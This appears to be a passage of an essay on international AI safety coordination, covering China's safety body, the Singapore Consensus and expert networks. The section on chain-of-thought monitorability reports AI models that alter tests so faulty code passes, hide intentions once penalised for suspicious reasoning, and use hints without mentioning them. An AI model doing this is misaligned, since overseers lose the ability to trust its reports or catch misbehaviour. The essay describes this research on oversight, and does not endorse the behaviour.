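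In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to study the origins of China's AI safety body. They trace it to concerns among a few Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Invitations to Bletchley and to sign a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI then made the subject more respectable in China. After Britain and America founded institutes, well-connected Chinese experts designed a body that could talk to them. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Venice may have helped, but the project had many other causes.

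The Chinese association is also weaker than the name "safety institute" suggests. It is a coalition of existing organisations that mainly represents China abroad. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it did not seem equipped to test models itself, although some of its members do. They suggested that the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 would show how much influence the association had within China, particularly if concrete commitments followed. The newsletter issue *Special Edition* reports that the association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety. It also reports that China published an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how China would carry them out.

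Chinese leaders now talk about controlling AI in language similar to the scientists'. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such remarks, including one that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Officials who have never read an IDAIS statement could reach the same view after watching an AI agent misbehave, so the similarity is weak evidence that the scientists influenced them.

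The London declaration made a checkable prediction, warning that within a year people with little technical skill would gain some hacking abilities that only states have now, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports. The signatories also asked for strong capacity to evaluate models. Governments still control much of that capacity. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Until then, the institute's testers could make little use of their skill on those models before release.

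### The Singapore Consensus and research money

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries to agree on priorities for technical safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus was meant to persuade governments and companies to invest more in that research and to work together even when they compete. If it succeeded, their spending on that research should have increased.

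The published Consensus can't have caused AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* grant call, because Singapore announced the call on 15 April, eleven days before the conference. The call offers up to S$1.2 million for a project lasting up to three years that combines technical and social research.

A later British fund fits the recommendation better, because rival companies and several governments are paying for the same research. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that the projects are spread across eight countries. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Canadian institute are also backers. But the fund might well exist without the Singapore meeting, since Britain's institute had its own reasons to fund such work and members of the Frontier Model Forum were already paying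 for outside research together.

Singapore's government has followed up on the Consensus. In February 2026, the minister Josephine Teo named updating it and improving testing tools as priorities for the next year, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. A new edition of the Consensus appeared in July. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes have also jointly tested whether AI agents leak private data during routine work. This fits the Consensus's priorities, but it also continues the Network's earlier tests of agents.

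The new edition of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds a section on preparing society for failures, because preventing them has not been enough. It also separates problems that need research from those whose existing solutions mainly need to be adopted. For example, methods for keeping abusive images of children out of training data are comparatively mature, and the main obstacle is getting developers to use them.

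Shared reporting of serious incidents is another of its priorities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for a network of experts hosted by China's World Internet Conference. Fewer than 30 percent of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Repeating the assessment would show whether more countries adopt these arrangements, which the experts keep recommending, though an increase could also come from new laws unrelated to their work.

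### A joint paper on written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If an agent writes that it will alter a test so that its faulty code passes, a monitoring program can stop it in time. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about 40 colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an appeal to preserve the ability to monitor models' reasoning.

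The paper warned that developers could accidentally lose the ability to monitor their models' reasoning. A model rewarded only for correct answers may drift into reasoning that people can't follow. A model penalized for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. Future models might also reason in numbers instead of words. The paper asked developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

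Companies started publishing ways to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. In October 2025 Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way to score whether a person can understand a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. In December OpenAI published 13 types of test. Its researchers found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that a smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger one while being easier to monitor, though this uses more computing power.

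But the companies were already working on this before July. In March, OpenAI researchers had shown that penalising a model for bad thoughts could teach it to conceal them. That spring, Anthropic reported that one of its models used hints in test questions but mentioned them only about a quarter of the time. Some of the researchers who did this work also signed the joint paper, much as some companies at Seoul promised frameworks they had already written. The paper probably helped make the subject a shared priority for companies, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes the subject.

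Measuring readable reasoning costs a company much less than protecting it. The best evidence of influence would be a company rejecting a cheaper or more powerful way of building models because it would make their reasoning unreadable. The published measurements don't show that any company has done this.

### The same people in several groups

Contributor lists show how closely these groups are connected.

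| Person | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | International Dialogues | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Steering committee | Founder | Co-chair |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | Steering committee | Founder | No |
| Andrew Yao | Senior adviser | Steering committee | Founder | No |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Senior adviser | Steering committee | Founder | No |
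| Stephen Casper | Writer | Lead writer | Not listed as a founder | No |
| Sören Mindermann | Adviser to the chair | Lead writer | Not listed as a founder | No |

Zhang and at least six others on the Singapore list also contributed to the World Internet Conference report. The UN panel overlaps less with these groups. Five of its 40 members worked on the 2025 or 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

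Shared members help ideas spread between Beijing, Singapore and London without any formal agreement. Because of this overlap, policymakers should not treat the same recommendation from three of these groups as three independent opinions. A mistaken view that Bengio and Russell share could appear in all three.

The groups are also incomplete. The 2026 Singapore Consensus had contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, which is an unusual achievement. But it lists none from xAI, DeepSeek or the American government.

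Co-authorship patterns also show a division within the field. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that more than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety, focused on the dangers of advanced systems, or AI ethics, focused on present harms such as bias. About 5 percent of the papers accounted for most of the links between the two. This suggests that a few well-chosen joint projects could connect the groups, but it does not show whether researchers test models differently after collaborating.

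Co-authorship across companies or borders has the same limitation. A paper with authors from Beijing and San Francisco shows that they worked together, but one of them may have moved. Much safety work inside companies is never published, and two companies can share an important warning without leaving a public record. The number of joint papers therefore depends on how openly companies publish as well as how much they cooperate.

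### What surveys add

Surveys can reach researchers who were not invited to Singapore or Venice. In late 2023 a team led by Katja Grace, who also wrote the study of Asilomar, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, 38 to 51 percent put the chance of AI causing an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more. So concern about extreme risk extends beyond the people who sign declarations, but it is far from unanimous. Only about 15 percent of those contacted responded, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer.

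Open letters are much worse evidence of what a field believes, because people who disagree don't sign. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign the October 2026 letter on containment and has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures.

Governments also have different priorities from the experts. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings found that governments were the only group to rank building their own countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. That may explain why ministers praise expert reports on safety and then sign declarations about access and investment.

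Surveys can also change behaviour by correcting what people believe about one another. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, respondents expected 47 percent of their colleagues to agree that larger models and more data could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. If safety staff underestimate how many of their rivals support testing before release, publishing the true figure could build the confidence that an assurance game requires. Publishing it would help less if their managers decide whether to test.

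### What rivals can safely share

Contact between rivals can spread dangerous knowledge as well as good practice. Methods for training models on human preferences began partly as safety research and later made chatbots far more useful and profitable. The 2026 Singapore Consensus states that much safety research serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost", but this claim is too optimistic as a general rule.

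In the 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues considered whether cooperation in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They judged two areas relatively suitable: ways of verifying what someone is doing with AI, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for managing risk.

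The Singapore Consensus cites this work and adds risk evaluations to the list. Two governments can safely agree on how to report a test's margin of error, but risk evaluations need more care. The questions in a good test of biological weapons knowledge may themselves be dangerous, and the results reveal how capable a country's best model is. The Network's joint tests largely avoided these problems by using public models and fairly harmless tasks.

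Verification is also attractive because, if it worked, it would supply what David Sacks said was missing between Washington and Beijing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants Chinese, American and other scientists to work out how to check a model's safety without exposing its weights or a company's trade secrets. The Singapore Consensus also proposes research on computer chips that could prove a company or state is keeping a promise. Scientists from both countries would have to help design these methods, because neither government is likely to trust a device that only the other side has examined.
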